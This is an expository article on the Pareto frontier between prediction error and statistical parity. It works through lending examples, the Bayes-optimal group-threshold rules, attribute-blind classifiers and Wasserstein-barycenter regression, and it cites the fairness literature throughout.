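# The trade-off between predictive accuracy and statistical parity, and how its Pareto frontier is estimated

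## Prediction loss, statistical parity and the curve between them

A predictive model satisfies statistical parity, a fairness condition, when its predictions have the same distribution in every group compared. If the prediction is yes or no, for example, women and men must receive a "yes" at the same rate. Imposing this condition usually makes a model less accurate. The size of the loss depends on the population, the kind of model and how large a difference between groups the user will tolerate. Researchers describe this trade-off with a curve called the Pareto frontier, which gives the lowest error attainable at each permitted difference.

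The models come from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program fits a prediction rule to past cases with known outcomes. For example, a bank may have each past borrower's features, such as income and education, and a label, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if they defaulted. The program looks for a rule that predicts the labels from the features. The bank then applies the rule to new applicants and lends to those predicted to repay.

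Prediction loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. For yes/no predictions, the usual loss is the prediction error, R, which is the probability that the prediction and the label disagree. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) base their main results on this measure in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. In lending, it gives equal weight to refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who defaults. A bank may weigh these two mistakes differently, so Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, replace error with the decision maker's utility. In their numerical example, a correct approval earns 1 unit, a wrong approval loses 0.5 and a refusal changes nothing.

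The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race. An attribute-aware model is allowed to use this attribute when predicting, while an attribute-blind model is not. Withholding the attribute does little for parity by itself, because a model can often infer it from other features.

Now suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the model approves 60 in the first group and 40 in the second. The selection rates, meaning the shares of each group that receive the favourable prediction, are 60% and 40%. The parity gap is the absolute difference between them, here 20 percentage points:

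gap = | P(prediction = 1 in group 1) − P(prediction = 1 in group 0) |

Statistical parity holds when the gap is zero. Much of the work allows a gap up to a tolerance δ. With δ at 10 percentage points, the bank could approve 55% of one group and 45% of the other. When the prediction is a number, such as a credit score, the gap is a distance between the two groups' whole distributions of predictions.

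American employment practice uses a ratio. Under the "four-fifths rule", an employer risks a discrimination claim if one group's hiring rate falls below four fifths of another's. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) traces this rule of thumb to federal guidelines of 1978. The bank's ratio of 40 to 60 is two thirds, so it would fail. When few people are selected, a gap can look small as a difference but large as a ratio. For example, selection rates of 5% and 1% differ by only 4 percentage points, but the lower rate is a fifth of the higher.

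### The origin of the criterion and the case against it

In machine learning, the criterion goes back to a December 2009 workshop paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, *Building classifiers with independency constraints*. They observed that undesirable dependencies in a model's training data carry over into its predictions, and proposed two ways to find an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. Zeng and colleagues credit them with the definition. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, cite work by Pedreshi and colleagues from a year earlier, but that line of research used logical rules to look for discrimination and fits the statistical definition less well. The condition also has other names, most commonly "demographic parity"; *Unravelling the (In)compatibility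 of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also lists "equal acceptance rate", "group fairness" and "benchmarking".

The best-known objection to statistical parity is that it can rule out even a perfect predictor. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes this objection with a lending case much like the one above. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in the first group and 40 of the 100 in the second would repay. A perfect predictor approves exactly those people, so it makes no errors, but it fails parity because the approval rates differ by 20 points. To satisfy parity, the bank must deliberately make at least 20 wrong decisions out of 200, because the two approval counts have to move 20 closer together and each wrong decision changes one count by one. The bank could refuse ten good payers in the first group and lend to ten future defaulters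 in the second, or lend to twenty future defaulters in the second. Either way the error is 10%, and a better model cannot reduce it. Hardt and colleagues thought it hard to call the perfect predictor discriminatory, since it only represents what actually happens.

Their second objection, taken from earlier work by Dwork and colleagues, is that parity restricts only the share of each group that is approved, not which people are approved. If two groups are the same size, a bank that approves 50 reliable borrowers in one and 50 people at random in the other satisfies parity exactly. Something close to this can happen without ill intent when the bank has little data on the second group.

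Hardt and colleagues proposed two other conditions, both of which a perfect predictor meets. Equal opportunity requires that, among people whose true label is favourable, the same share of each group receives the favourable prediction. Equalized odds also requires this among people whose true label is unfavourable. Many experiments report gaps in one of these conditions instead of the parity gap, and *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) studies a frontier for equalized odds, under the name "separation". A curve for one condition cannot be used as the curve for another, even on the same data.

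People still use parity mostly because it doesn't use the label. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, consider it suitable where the true label is missing or unreliable, and they note that fairness conditions a perfect predictor always meets may perpetuate any bias in the labels. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) names employment, credit and criminal justice as fields where reliable labels are hard to get. For example, a bank learns who repays only from the people it lent to.

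Equal selection rates can also be defended on moral grounds, as a correction for group differences in recorded qualifications that come from faulty measurement or unjust social conditions. Hertweck and colleagues found this argument incomplete. They constructed two counterexamples to the rule that parity is right exactly when the differences have such causes.

The perfect-predictor objection applies whenever the groups differ in how often the label is favourable. The arithmetic is undisputed, but people disagree about whether predictions should be judged against the label. In medicine they often should be, as in Grazioso and colleagues' example of an illness that is more prevalent in one sex, where clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis. The objection is much weaker in hiring, where the label may be a past manager's rating. The same question applies to the frontier, because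 its error is always measured against the recorded label.

### Dominance and the frontier

Suppose the bank has trained four candidate models and measured each one's error and parity gap:

| Model | Error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 20 points |
| B | 13% | 10 points |
| C | 14% | 12 points |
| D | 16% | 2 points |

Model C is a poor choice whatever the bank's priorities, because B makes fewer errors and has a smaller gap. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one, so B dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the lower error and B has the smaller gap. D has the highest error, but no model dominates it because it has the smallest gap. The undominated models, A, B and D, form the frontier. Which of the three the bank should use depends on how much error it will accept for a smaller gap.

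The trade-off function T(δ) turns the frontier into a rule for looking up a price. Zeng and colleagues define it as the lowest error among all models whose gap is at most δ:

T(δ) = inf { R(f) : gap(f) ≤ δ }

Here f runs over the available models, and "inf" is the minimum, or the value that errors can approach if no model attains it exactly. For the bank's four models the function takes these values:

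| Tolerance δ | Models allowed | T(δ) | Rise over 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points or more | A, B, C, D | 12% | none |
| 12 to under 20 | B, C, D | 13% | 1 point |
| 10 to under 12 | B, D | 13% | 1 point |
| 2 to under 10 | D | 16% | 4 points |
| under 2 | none | – | – |

The last column shows the cost of parity, which is the rise in error from the unconstrained optimum to the optimum at the given tolerance. T never rises as δ grows, because any model that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. Some points on the graph of T are not on the frontier. At a tolerance of 15 points, T is 13%, but B achieves the same error with a gap of 10 points, so the pair (13%, 15 points) is dominated.

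The table has steps because it includes only four models. If the bank tossed a coin for each applicant to choose between A and B, its error would be 12.5% and its gap 15 points, halfway between the two models, provided both favour the same group. Zeng and colleagues' definition allows randomised rules like this one, so the curve over all predictors doesn't have these steps. That curve also has a value where the table's last row is empty, because approving everybody gives a gap of exactly zero.

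Some researchers instead fix the accuracy first. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) defines the trade-off as the smallest gap attainable at a required accuracy. If the bank requires 85% accuracy, it can use A, B or C, and the smallest gap is B's 10 points. At 84% it can also use D, and the gap drops to 2 points. If no model reaches the required accuracy, Taufiq and colleagues set the value to 1, the largest possible gap. Both definitions trace the same frontier, with the axes swapped.

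### Three curves under one name

"All available models" can refer to very different sets of models, and the choice of set determines what the frontier describes. Researchers use "Pareto frontier" or "trade-off curve" for at least three different objects.

The best possible curve is the frontier over all possible predictors, given full knowledge of how features, labels and groups are distributed in the population. Zeng and colleagues study this curve in their theory, as does *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which describes it as the limit for a classifier with unlimited data and computing power. It depends on the population and the chosen features. A bank may get a better curve by collecting a more informative feature, but switching to a larger neural network alone cannot take it below the old one.

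The model-class curve is the frontier over one family of models, such as all the settings of a given neural network architecture. Taufiq and colleagues define their trade-off this way. Wilms and Heitz note that several earlier frontiers cover only neural networks or only logistic regression, and so leave open whether another kind of rule would do better.

A method's curve consists of the points it reaches as its user adjusts the trade-off between accuracy and parity. Sakata and Fukuchi use separate notation for this curve and the best possible curve, and they judge a method by how closely its curve approximates the best possible one. Each method has its own curve, and Wang and colleagues cite a survey that had found nearly 400 fairness algorithms by 2022.

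With error on the vertical axis, each of these curves lies on or above the one before it. A model class is a subset of all predictors, so at any tolerance the lowest error within the class is at least the lowest error overall. The models that a method produces are in turn a subset of the class, so their lowest error is at least the lowest in the class. Training usually misses the best model in the class, partly because the data are finite and partly because the procedure minimises a smooth substitute for the true error and gap. In papers that plot accuracy instead of error, the order is reversed and the best possible curve is on top.

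The ordering holds only under two conditions. First, all three curves must allow the same inputs, because an attribute-aware method can do better than the best possible attribute-blind curve by using information that blind predictors lack. Second, error and gap must be those of the whole population, because on a finite test sample a method's points can fall on the wrong side of a curve by chance. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated the same model on two draws of test data from COMPAS, a set of American criminal-justice records, and got two curves that differed visibly at accuracies between 62% and 66%.

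Wang and colleagues attribute the best possible curve to the data and call the limit it sets "aleatoric discrimination". A model's shortfall from that curve is "epistemic discrimination", which they attribute to choices made in development. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) argue in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* that new methods, which are usually compared with one another, should have to close the gap to the best possible curve. If D is the best that the bank's method can do at a tolerance of 2 points, and the best possible error there is 14%, then 2 of D's 16 points of error are not due to the parity requirement, and better modelling could in principle remove them.

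A method's curve can understate the increase in error that parity requires. The ordering of the curves concerns their heights, but this increase is the difference between two heights on the same curve, and a weak class of models can make it very small. An extreme example is a class whose only model approves everyone. In the bank's population, where half of all applicants would repay, that model has an error of 50% and a gap of zero at every tolerance, so its curve shows no increase in error from requiring parity.

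## How the best possible classifier changes as the allowed gap shrinks

With yes/no predictions and two groups, the most accurate rule for any allowed gap approves people whose chance of a positive label exceeds their group's threshold. As the allowed gap shrinks, the two groups' thresholds move apart.

The class probability, η, is the probability that a person's label is positive given their features and group. Of 100 loan applicants with a class probability of 0.7, about 70 would repay. A real bank can only estimate these probabilities, but here we assume they are known.

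### The threshold rule

With no limit on the gap, the bank makes the fewest errors by approving everyone whose class probability η is above 1/2. An approval is wrong with probability 1 − η and a refusal with probability η, so approving someone instead of refusing them changes the expected error by 1 − 2η. Approval therefore lowers the expected error by 0.4 at η = 0.7 and raises it by 0.1 at η = 0.45.

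Let f be the probability that the bank approves a given applicant, a the applicant's group (1 or 0), and p_a that group's share of all applicants. The error and the gap are then

R(f) = E[η] + E[f × (1 − 2η)]

D(f) = E[f × (2a − 1)/p_a]

where E is the average over all applicants. The term E[η] is the error of a bank that refuses everybody. D is the gap with its sign kept, so it is positive when group 1 has the higher selection rate. The factor 2a − 1 equals +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 0. Dividing by p_a reflects the fact that one approval moves the selection rate of a small group more than that of a large one.

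Both formulas are linear in f, so approving an applicant changes accuracy and the gap by fixed amounts, whatever the bank decides about the others. Zeng and colleagues noticed that this gives the bank's problem the same form as one that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved in 1933, which was to find the test that detects a real effect as often as possible while keeping false alarms under a limit. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best test flags the cases with the most detection per unit of false alarm. The bank maximizes accuracy instead of detection and limits the gap instead of false alarms.

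Suppose, then, that the bank puts a price t on the gap and minimises R + tD. It can do this one applicant at a time. Approval pays when the gain in accuracy, 2η − 1, exceeds the charge for the gap, t(2a − 1)/p_a. Rearranged, the rule is:

approve if η > 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2p_a)

This is Theorem 4.2 of Zeng and colleagues, applied to statistical parity. Their Corollary 4.3 omits the 2 from the shift's denominator, but Sharma and colleagues keep it in their restatement. Omitting it only rescales t, but t then no longer equals the rate at which the best achievable accuracy falls as the allowed gap shrinks.

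If the rule's gap is exactly δ for some positive t, no other rule with a gap of at most δ has a lower error. By construction, no rule has a lower value of R + tD. A competing rule with a gap of at most δ has a tD that is no larger, so if its error R were lower, its total would be lower too, which is impossible.

The bank still has to find t. Zeng and colleagues prove that D never rises as t grows. The bank can therefore start at t = 0, the unconstrained rule, and stop there if the gap is within the tolerance. Otherwise it raises t until the gap equals δ. If group 0 starts with the higher selection rate, t is negative and the thresholds move the other way.

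The two thresholds move by different amounts when the groups differ in size. If group 1 makes up 80% of applicants and t is 0.08, group 1's threshold rises by 0.05, to 0.55, while group 0's falls by 0.2, to 0.3. The smaller group's threshold moves four times as far because each changed decision in that group closes four times as much of the gap.

Zeng and colleagues built on two earlier results. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, a study prompted by pretrial detention in Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that group thresholds are optimal under exact parity. In the lending case, parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group, and for any given share it makes the fewest errors by approving the applicants with the highest class probabilities. Menon and Williamson (2018) extended the threshold result to approximate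 parity in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*. Zeng and colleagues added an explicit formula for the thresholds at every tolerance.

The rule also applies to other losses and to more than two groups. When some mistakes are worse than others, the thresholds start from a value other than 1/2. In Wilms and Heitz's example, a correct approval earns 1 and a wrong one loses 0.5, so approval breaks even at a class probability of 1/3. The group thresholds start there and move apart as the allowed gap shrinks. With several groups and exact parity, Zeng and colleagues show that group a's threshold is 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), where the t_a sum to zero. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers several sensitive attributes at once, such as sex and race, and also derives shifted thresholds, though the shifts can differ from person to person.

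### A worked example

Suppose two groups are the same size, with class probabilities spread uniformly between 0 and 0.8 in group 0 and between 0.2 and 1 in group 1. As in the lending case above, 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 would repay on average, but the bank no longer knows exactly who would.

Without a constraint, the bank approves everyone above 0.5. That is 37.5% of group 0 and 62.5% of group 1, a gap of 25 percentage points. The error rate is 28.75%, and no rule can lower it because the features leave some applicants' outcomes uncertain.

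When the two groups are the same size, the thresholds simplify to 0.5 − t for group 0 and 0.5 + t for group 1. Each time t rises by 0.01, the classifier approves another 1.25% of group 0 and refuses another 1.25% of group 1. The gap is therefore 0.25 − 2.5t, which reaches zero at t = 0.1.

| Tolerance δ | t | Threshold, group 0 | Threshold, group 1 | Selection rates | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
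| 25 points | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 37.5% and 62.5% | 28.75% |
| 20 points | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 40% and 60% | 28.80% |
| 12.5 points | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 43.75% and 56.25% | 29.06% |
| 5 points | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 47.5% and 52.5% | 29.55% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% and 50% | 30.00% |

Exact parity raises the error rate by 1.25 percentage points. One eighth of group 0, the applicants between 0.4 and 0.5, now receive loans, while one eighth of group 1, those between 0.5 and 0.6, no longer do. The increase in error is small because the unconstrained decision for these applicants was only slightly better than the opposite one.

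The bank has to apply two standards, lending to a member of group 0 with a 45% chance of repaying and refusing a member of group 1 with a 55% chance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the unconstrained rule satisfies an important understanding of equality, because its single threshold holds everyone to the same standard. No rule in this example can satisfy both that idea and statistical parity with the fewest possible errors.

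### The price of the next point

For any tolerance from 0 to 25 points, the curve in the example is

T(δ) = 0.2875 + 0.2(0.25 − δ)²

Halving the gap from 25 points to 12.5 raises the error by 0.31 points, a quarter of the 1.25-point increase from eliminating the gap entirely. The first point of reduction adds 0.002 points of error, while the last adds about 0.1, roughly fifty times as much.

This is because the bank first reverses the decisions that add the least error. Reversing a decision about someone with class probability η adds |2η − 1| to the expected error, which is 0.02 at η = 0.49 and 0.2 at η = 0.4. As t grows, the bank has to reverse decisions about people whose class probabilities are further from 1/2.

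The slope of the curve is −t, so t is the rate at which error rises as the allowed gap shrinks, in points of error per point of gap. Zeng and colleagues prove this by bounding the rise in error between two tolerances. Tightening the tolerance from δ₂ to δ₁ raises the error by at least t(δ₂) × (δ₂ − δ₁) and at most t(δ₁) × (δ₂ − δ₁). As the two tolerances approach each other, the bounds on the rise per point of gap converge to a single value, which gives the slope. In the example, t goes from 0.02 at a tolerance of 20 points to 0.06 at 10 points, so the error must rise by between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The actual rise is 0.4 points.

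Since t can only grow as the tolerance shrinks, the curve is convex, so it never gets flatter on the way towards exact parity. The coin toss between two models, described earlier, also shows this. It averages their errors and signed gaps, so the best curve can't rise above the straight line joining any two of its points. Menon and Williamson had also proved convexity for fairness measures they could rewrite as a cost-weighted error, such as the difference in selection rates. They caution that the proof doesn't cover the ratio behind the four-fifths rule.

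The error added by each further one-point reduction in the gap also has an upper limit. Sharma and colleagues prove that values of t between 0 and the larger group's population share are enough to trace the whole frontier. For statistical parity, values up to the smaller group's share are enough, because reversing decisions for 1% of that group moves the gap by one point and each reversal adds at most one error. Reducing the gap by one point therefore adds at most half a point of error when the groups are equal in size, and at most a tenth of a point when the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants.

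### Why better information can make parity dearer

Now give the bank the perfect predictor discussed earlier, which has no errors and a gap of 20 points. Every class probability is 0 or 1, so no close calls remain. Every reversal is a certain mistake, and the price of parity is at its ceiling of one half from the start:

T(δ) = (0.2 − δ)/2

Exact parity adds 10 points of error here, eight times as much as in the worked example. The curve is also a straight line, because every reversal adds the same amount of error. Menon and Williamson found the same contrast in their illustrations, where perfectly predictable labels gave linear frontiers and noisy labels gave curved ones.

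The better-informed bank can always ignore what it has learned, so its lowest error at a given tolerance is never higher than before. At exact parity, its error falls from 30% to 10%. But the difference between its constrained and unconstrained error grows, because the information removes all 28.75 points of error from the unconstrained rule and only 20 of the 30 points from the rule at parity.

More information doesn't always raise the cost, either. A bank that knows only each applicant's group would approve all of group 1 and none of group 0, and would have to give up the only useful thing it knows to reach parity:

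| What the bank knows | Error, no limit | Gap, no limit | Error at exact parity | Cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 40% | 100 points | 50% | 10 points |
| Class probabilities as in the worked example | 28.75% | 25 points | 30% | 1.25 points |
| Who will repay | 0% | 20 points | 10% | 10 points |

In these populations, parity reduces accuracy least for the bank in the middle, which has many applicants whose probability of a positive label is near 1/2. A small loss of accuracy under parity can therefore mean that the labels are hard to predict, and it is not evidence that the groups are alike.

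Base rates, the shares of each group with a positive label, set a floor under the error whatever the features are. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates − parity gap

The proof has two steps. First, the error in each group is at least the distance between the group's selection rate and its base rate. For example, approving 50% of a group in which 40% would repay makes at least 10% of the decisions wrong. Second, the distance between the two groups' base rates is at most the sum of three distances: from the first group's base rate to its selection rate, from that selection rate to the second group's selection rate (the parity gap), and from the second group's selection rate to its base rate.

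With base rates of 40% and 60%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 points under exact parity. The bank that knows who will repay achieves the minimum for every tolerance up to 20 points. In the worked example, the error rates add up to 60 points at parity, three times the minimum, because most of the error comes from uncertainty about individuals.

The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' errors, not for the increase in error caused by parity. Zhao and Gordon tested it on Adult, a set of American census records from 1994 in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year, a difference in base rates of 19.7 points. A neural network trained without any fairness constraint already had group errors adding up to 27.5 points. Since that is above the 19.7-point floor, the bound alone cannot show that parity would have increased the network's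 error. When Zhao and Gordon trained the network to hide sex from its internal representation, the gap fell from 18.9 points to 3.2 and the sum of the errors rose to 29.5.

The bound also gives the groups' errors equal weight, however small one group is, while a classifier's overall error can be low even if its error on a small group is high. As Zhao and Gordon note, under exact parity at least one group's error must be at least half the difference in base rates, or nearly 10% on Adult.

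### When the bank needs a lottery

In the worked example, almost nobody has a class probability exactly at a threshold, so how the bank treats such people makes no difference. When the features take only a few values, a large group of identical applicants can sit exactly at a threshold. Approving all of them may push the gap above the permitted limit, and refusing all of them may leave it below.

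The bank that knows only each applicant's group is in this position. Without a lottery, it can only approve all or none of each group, so its gap is either 0 or 100 points, and at a tolerance of 25 points it can't get its error below 50%. If it refuses group 0 and uses a lottery to approve a quarter of group 1, its gap is 25 points and its error is 47.5%.

*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example in which random decisions reduce error at exact parity. The two groups are the same size. Everyone in the advantaged group has identical features, and 75% of them have a positive label. Half of the disadvantaged group have a 50% chance of a positive label, and the other half have no chance of one. Without randomization, the only ways to satisfy parity are to approve everyone or no one, and either gives an error of 50%.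 Approving each member of the advantaged group with 50% probability, and only the half of the disadvantaged group who have a chance of a positive label, also satisfies parity and lowers the error to 37.5%.

Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that in a broad setting the optimal rule is still a threshold for each group even when lotteries are allowed, with randomisation at most for people exactly at the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid ties at the threshold by assuming that class probabilities have a continuous distribution. They note that an arbitrarily small amount of smoothing makes this true, which in practice amounts to breaking ties at random.

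Agarwal and Deshpande mention the practical drawback that a person who applies twice may get different answers. A bank could prevent that by making one random draw for each applicant and keeping the result, but two identical applicants could still receive different answers.

### Rules that cannot use the attribute

The group thresholds require an attribute-aware model. When the bank may use the attribute in training but not when it decides about an applicant, it can only go by how strongly the features point to one group or the other. Let q be the probability that an applicant with given features belongs to group 1, and let η now be the chance of repayment given the features alone. The best attribute-blind rule, also from Zeng and colleagues, is

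approve if η > 1/2 + t(q − p₁)/(2p₀p₁)

When the groups are the same size, the threshold is 1/2 + t(2q − 1), where q is the probability, given an applicant's features, that they belong to group 1. If t is 0.1, the threshold is the ordinary 0.5 for an applicant equally likely to belong to either group, 0.58 for one who is 90% likely to belong to group 1, and 0.44 for one who is 20% likely to. When the features determine the group, q is 0 or 1 and the thresholds are the same as in the attribute-aware rule. Menon and Williamson had derived this kind of shift earlier, with the attribute-aware thresholds as the special case in which one feature reveals the group perfectly.

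Blindness can be expensive. Suppose that the bank in the worked example sees a single credit score, equal to the class probability, and not the group. Its unconstrained rule is unchanged, with an error of 28.75% and a gap of 25 points. Scores between 0.2 and 0.8 are equally common in both groups, so changing decisions there, including all the close calls, does nothing for the gap. Only scores below 0.2, which always belong to group 0, and scores above 0.8, which always belong to group 1, are of any use. To reach parity at the least cost, the bank has to approve scores from 0.1 to 0.2 and refuse scores from 0.8 to 0.9, while treating everyone else as before. The curve becomes

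T(δ) = 0.2875 + 0.3(0.25 − δ) + 0.2(0.25 − δ)²

and the error at exact parity is 37.5%, compared with 30% for the attribute-aware bank. The cost of parity is seven times as high. The rule is also absurd on its face, because it lends to people with a 15% chance of repaying and refuses people with an 85% chance.

The result is the opposite if the bank sees only each applicant's rank within their own group, which doesn't reveal the group. The most accurate blind rule then approves the upper half of the ranks, which already satisfies parity. Its error is 30% at every tolerance, so enforcing parity doesn't increase the error along this blind curve. The blind bank is still no more accurate than the attribute-aware bank, which also has 30% error at exact parity and has lower error at every looser tolerance.

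The blind curve can touch the aware curve, as it does here, but it can never drop below it, because an attribute-aware bank can use any blind rule by ignoring the attribute. The two curves coincide when the features reveal the group completely. The experiments in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) are consistent with this. Attribute-aware models were generally more accurate and had larger gaps before correction, but after correction they reached smaller gaps than the blind models in most cases.

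### The dispute over using the attribute

Many methods use the sensitive attribute during training but produce a model that doesn't use it to make predictions. The aim is to reduce the gap between groups without formally treating anyone differently because of their group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argued in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this approach tends to defeat its own purpose, and that a decision maker who wants similar selection rates should use the attribute openly.

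If a blind rule has the same selection rate in each group as the best attribute-aware rule, it is at most as accurate as that rule, and equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

The other argument for group thresholds is that, within each group, a person with a higher class probability never loses out to someone with a lower one. A blind method doesn't guarantee this. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had always hired on work experience alone. The men had about 11 years of experience on average and the women about 5, and the women tended to have longer hair. When they applied a published blind method to equalise the hiring rates, it nearly did so, but by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have had under the old practice because their hair was short, and some long-haired men with too little experience gained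 jobs.

They found a milder form of the effect in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. In the test data, the blind method turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women, the group it was supposed to help. The women's selection rate was 71.4% of the men's before correction, and the blind method could raise that to 77.6% at most. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% when accuracy fell by less than one more percentage point.

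These figures overstate the loss from blindness. The blind method minimises an approximation of the gap, so some of its shortfall comes from the method rather than the missing attribute. The theorem doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't give the size of the loss.

The case for blindness is mainly legal and practical. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) notes that the law may forbid direct use of the attribute, and that the decision maker may not have it at prediction time. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employment discrimination based on certain protected characteristics. Leaving the attribute out may not be enough to comply, since disparate treatment also covers intentional discrimination through proxies. Lipton and colleagues argue that if the other features completely reveal the group, a blind model can reproduce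 any attribute-aware rule and should be no less legally suspect. They also warn that such methods reward companies for collecting features that predict the group but are unrelated to the outcome.

The two sides disagree about whether it matters in itself that a model doesn't take the attribute as an input. The formula for the blind rule weakens the case that it does, because q is an estimate of the attribute and the rule treats people differently according to that estimate. Lipton and colleagues had conjectured this from simulations, and later researchers proved it for classification. This doesn't settle whether group thresholds are acceptable. Lipton and colleagues grant that people may see the thresholds as discrimination in their own right, and that whether they are acceptable depends on the history of the groups involved. They give the example of Asian students in American higher education,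 who are both over-represented and discriminated against.

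## The curve when the prediction is a number

A model that predicts a number, such as pay, an insurance price or a grade, has no selection rate until someone sets a cutoff. Statistical parity for such a model means equal selection rates at every possible cutoff, because a single cutoff can mislead. Suppose a firm's model predicts an hourly wage of $12 for everyone in group 0, $8 for half of group 1 and $16 for the other half. A cutoff of $10 favours group 0 by 50 percentage points and a cutoff of $14 favours group 1 by 50 points, although the two groups' average predicted wages are equal.

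### Four measures of the gap

Let F_a(t) be the share of group a whose prediction is at most t, and let Q_a(u) be the prediction at rank u in group a, so that Q_a(0.5) is the group's median. The simplest measure is the difference in means:

| E[f in group 1] − E[f in group 0] |

It misses every difference in shape, including the one in the wage example.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest parity gap that any single cutoff could produce:

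KS = max over t of | F₁(t) − F₀(t) |

The KS distance doesn't measure how far apart two groups' predictions are. If the groups' predicted wages don't overlap, the distance is 1 whether the gap between them is a cent or $100.

Total variation (TV) compares the groups on any set A of values, not only on those below a cutoff:

TV = max over A of | P₁(f in A) − P₀(f in A) |

It is never smaller than the KS distance, and it can be very large for differences that nobody would care about.

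The Wasserstein-2 distance compares people who hold the same rank in their own groups. It squares the differences between their predictions, averages over all ranks and takes the square root:

W₂ = ( ∫ (Q₁(u) − Q₀(u))² du )^½, with u running from 0 to 1

The result is in the units of the prediction, here dollars. A few extreme predictions can dominate it because of the squaring. It can also be tiny even when a cutoff would separate the groups completely.

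| Predicted hourly wages | Difference in means | KS | TV | W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 all at $12, group 1 half at $8 and half at $16 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | $4 |
| Same range, but even numbers of cents in group 0 and odd in group 1 | $0.01 | about 0 | 1 | $0.01 |
| Group 0 all at $11.99, group 1 all at $12.01 | $0.02 | 1 | 1 | $0.02 |
| Identical, except that the top 1% of group 1 get $100 more | $1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | $10 |

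Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, prefer the Wasserstein distance. They argue that if a firm multiplied all its wages by ten, the disparity between groups should grow, but the KS and TV distances would stay the same. This argument is convincing when the firm pays the predicted wage, but if the firm will only apply a cutoff to the prediction, the KS distance is more relevant. Chzhen and Schreuder also prove that a small Wasserstein distance guarantees a small KS distance when the predictions aren't too concentrated, though dividing the Wasserstein distance by four only halves their bound on the KS distance.

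### The best predictor at exact parity

Regression, the prediction of a number, usually minimises the squared error, which is the average of (Y − f)², where Y is the recorded outcome. Without a parity requirement, the best predictor f* is the average outcome among people with the same features and group. The squared error of any other predictor f is

E(Y − f)² = E(Y − f*)² + E(f* − f)²

No model can remove the first term, which is noise. The increase in error due to parity is therefore the second term, the average squared distance the predictions must move from f*.

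Exact parity requires both groups' predictions to have the same distribution. Keeping everyone's rank within their group achieves this with the smallest average squared change in predictions. Suppose two people in the same group have best predictions of $10 and $12, and their new predictions must be $11 and $13 in some order. The squared changes add up to 1 + 1 = 2 if they keep their order and 9 + 1 = 10 if they swap. When ranks are kept, the average squared change for a group equals the squared Wasserstein distance between its old distribution and the new one.

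It remains to choose the common distribution. At each rank u, one wage has to replace both Q₀(u) and Q₁(u), and the wage with the lowest average squared distance from the two is their mean, weighted by the groups' population shares p₀ and p₁. The distribution built this way is called the Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. The best predictor at exact parity is

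g(x, a) = p₀Q₀(u) + p₁Q₁(u), where u = F_a(f*(x, a))

For example, someone at the 70th percentile of group 0 gets the weighted average of the two groups' 70th-percentile wages. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) proved this formula. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) independently reached a similar result that also covers predictions of several numbers at once. Both results assume that no single value accounts for a positive share of a group's predictions. Otherwise people tie for the same rank, and parity may need a lottery, as it did for yes/no decisions.

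The formula leaves the population's average prediction unchanged, so the firm's total wage bill stays the same. It also never reverses the order of two people in the same group, a property Lipton and colleagues counted in favour of group thresholds. But this means it preserves any bias in that order. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, note that if the model underrates a subgroup, such as women with darker skin, correcting for sex alone can leave that subgroup at a disadvantage. They propose letting experts specify the shape of the common distribution.

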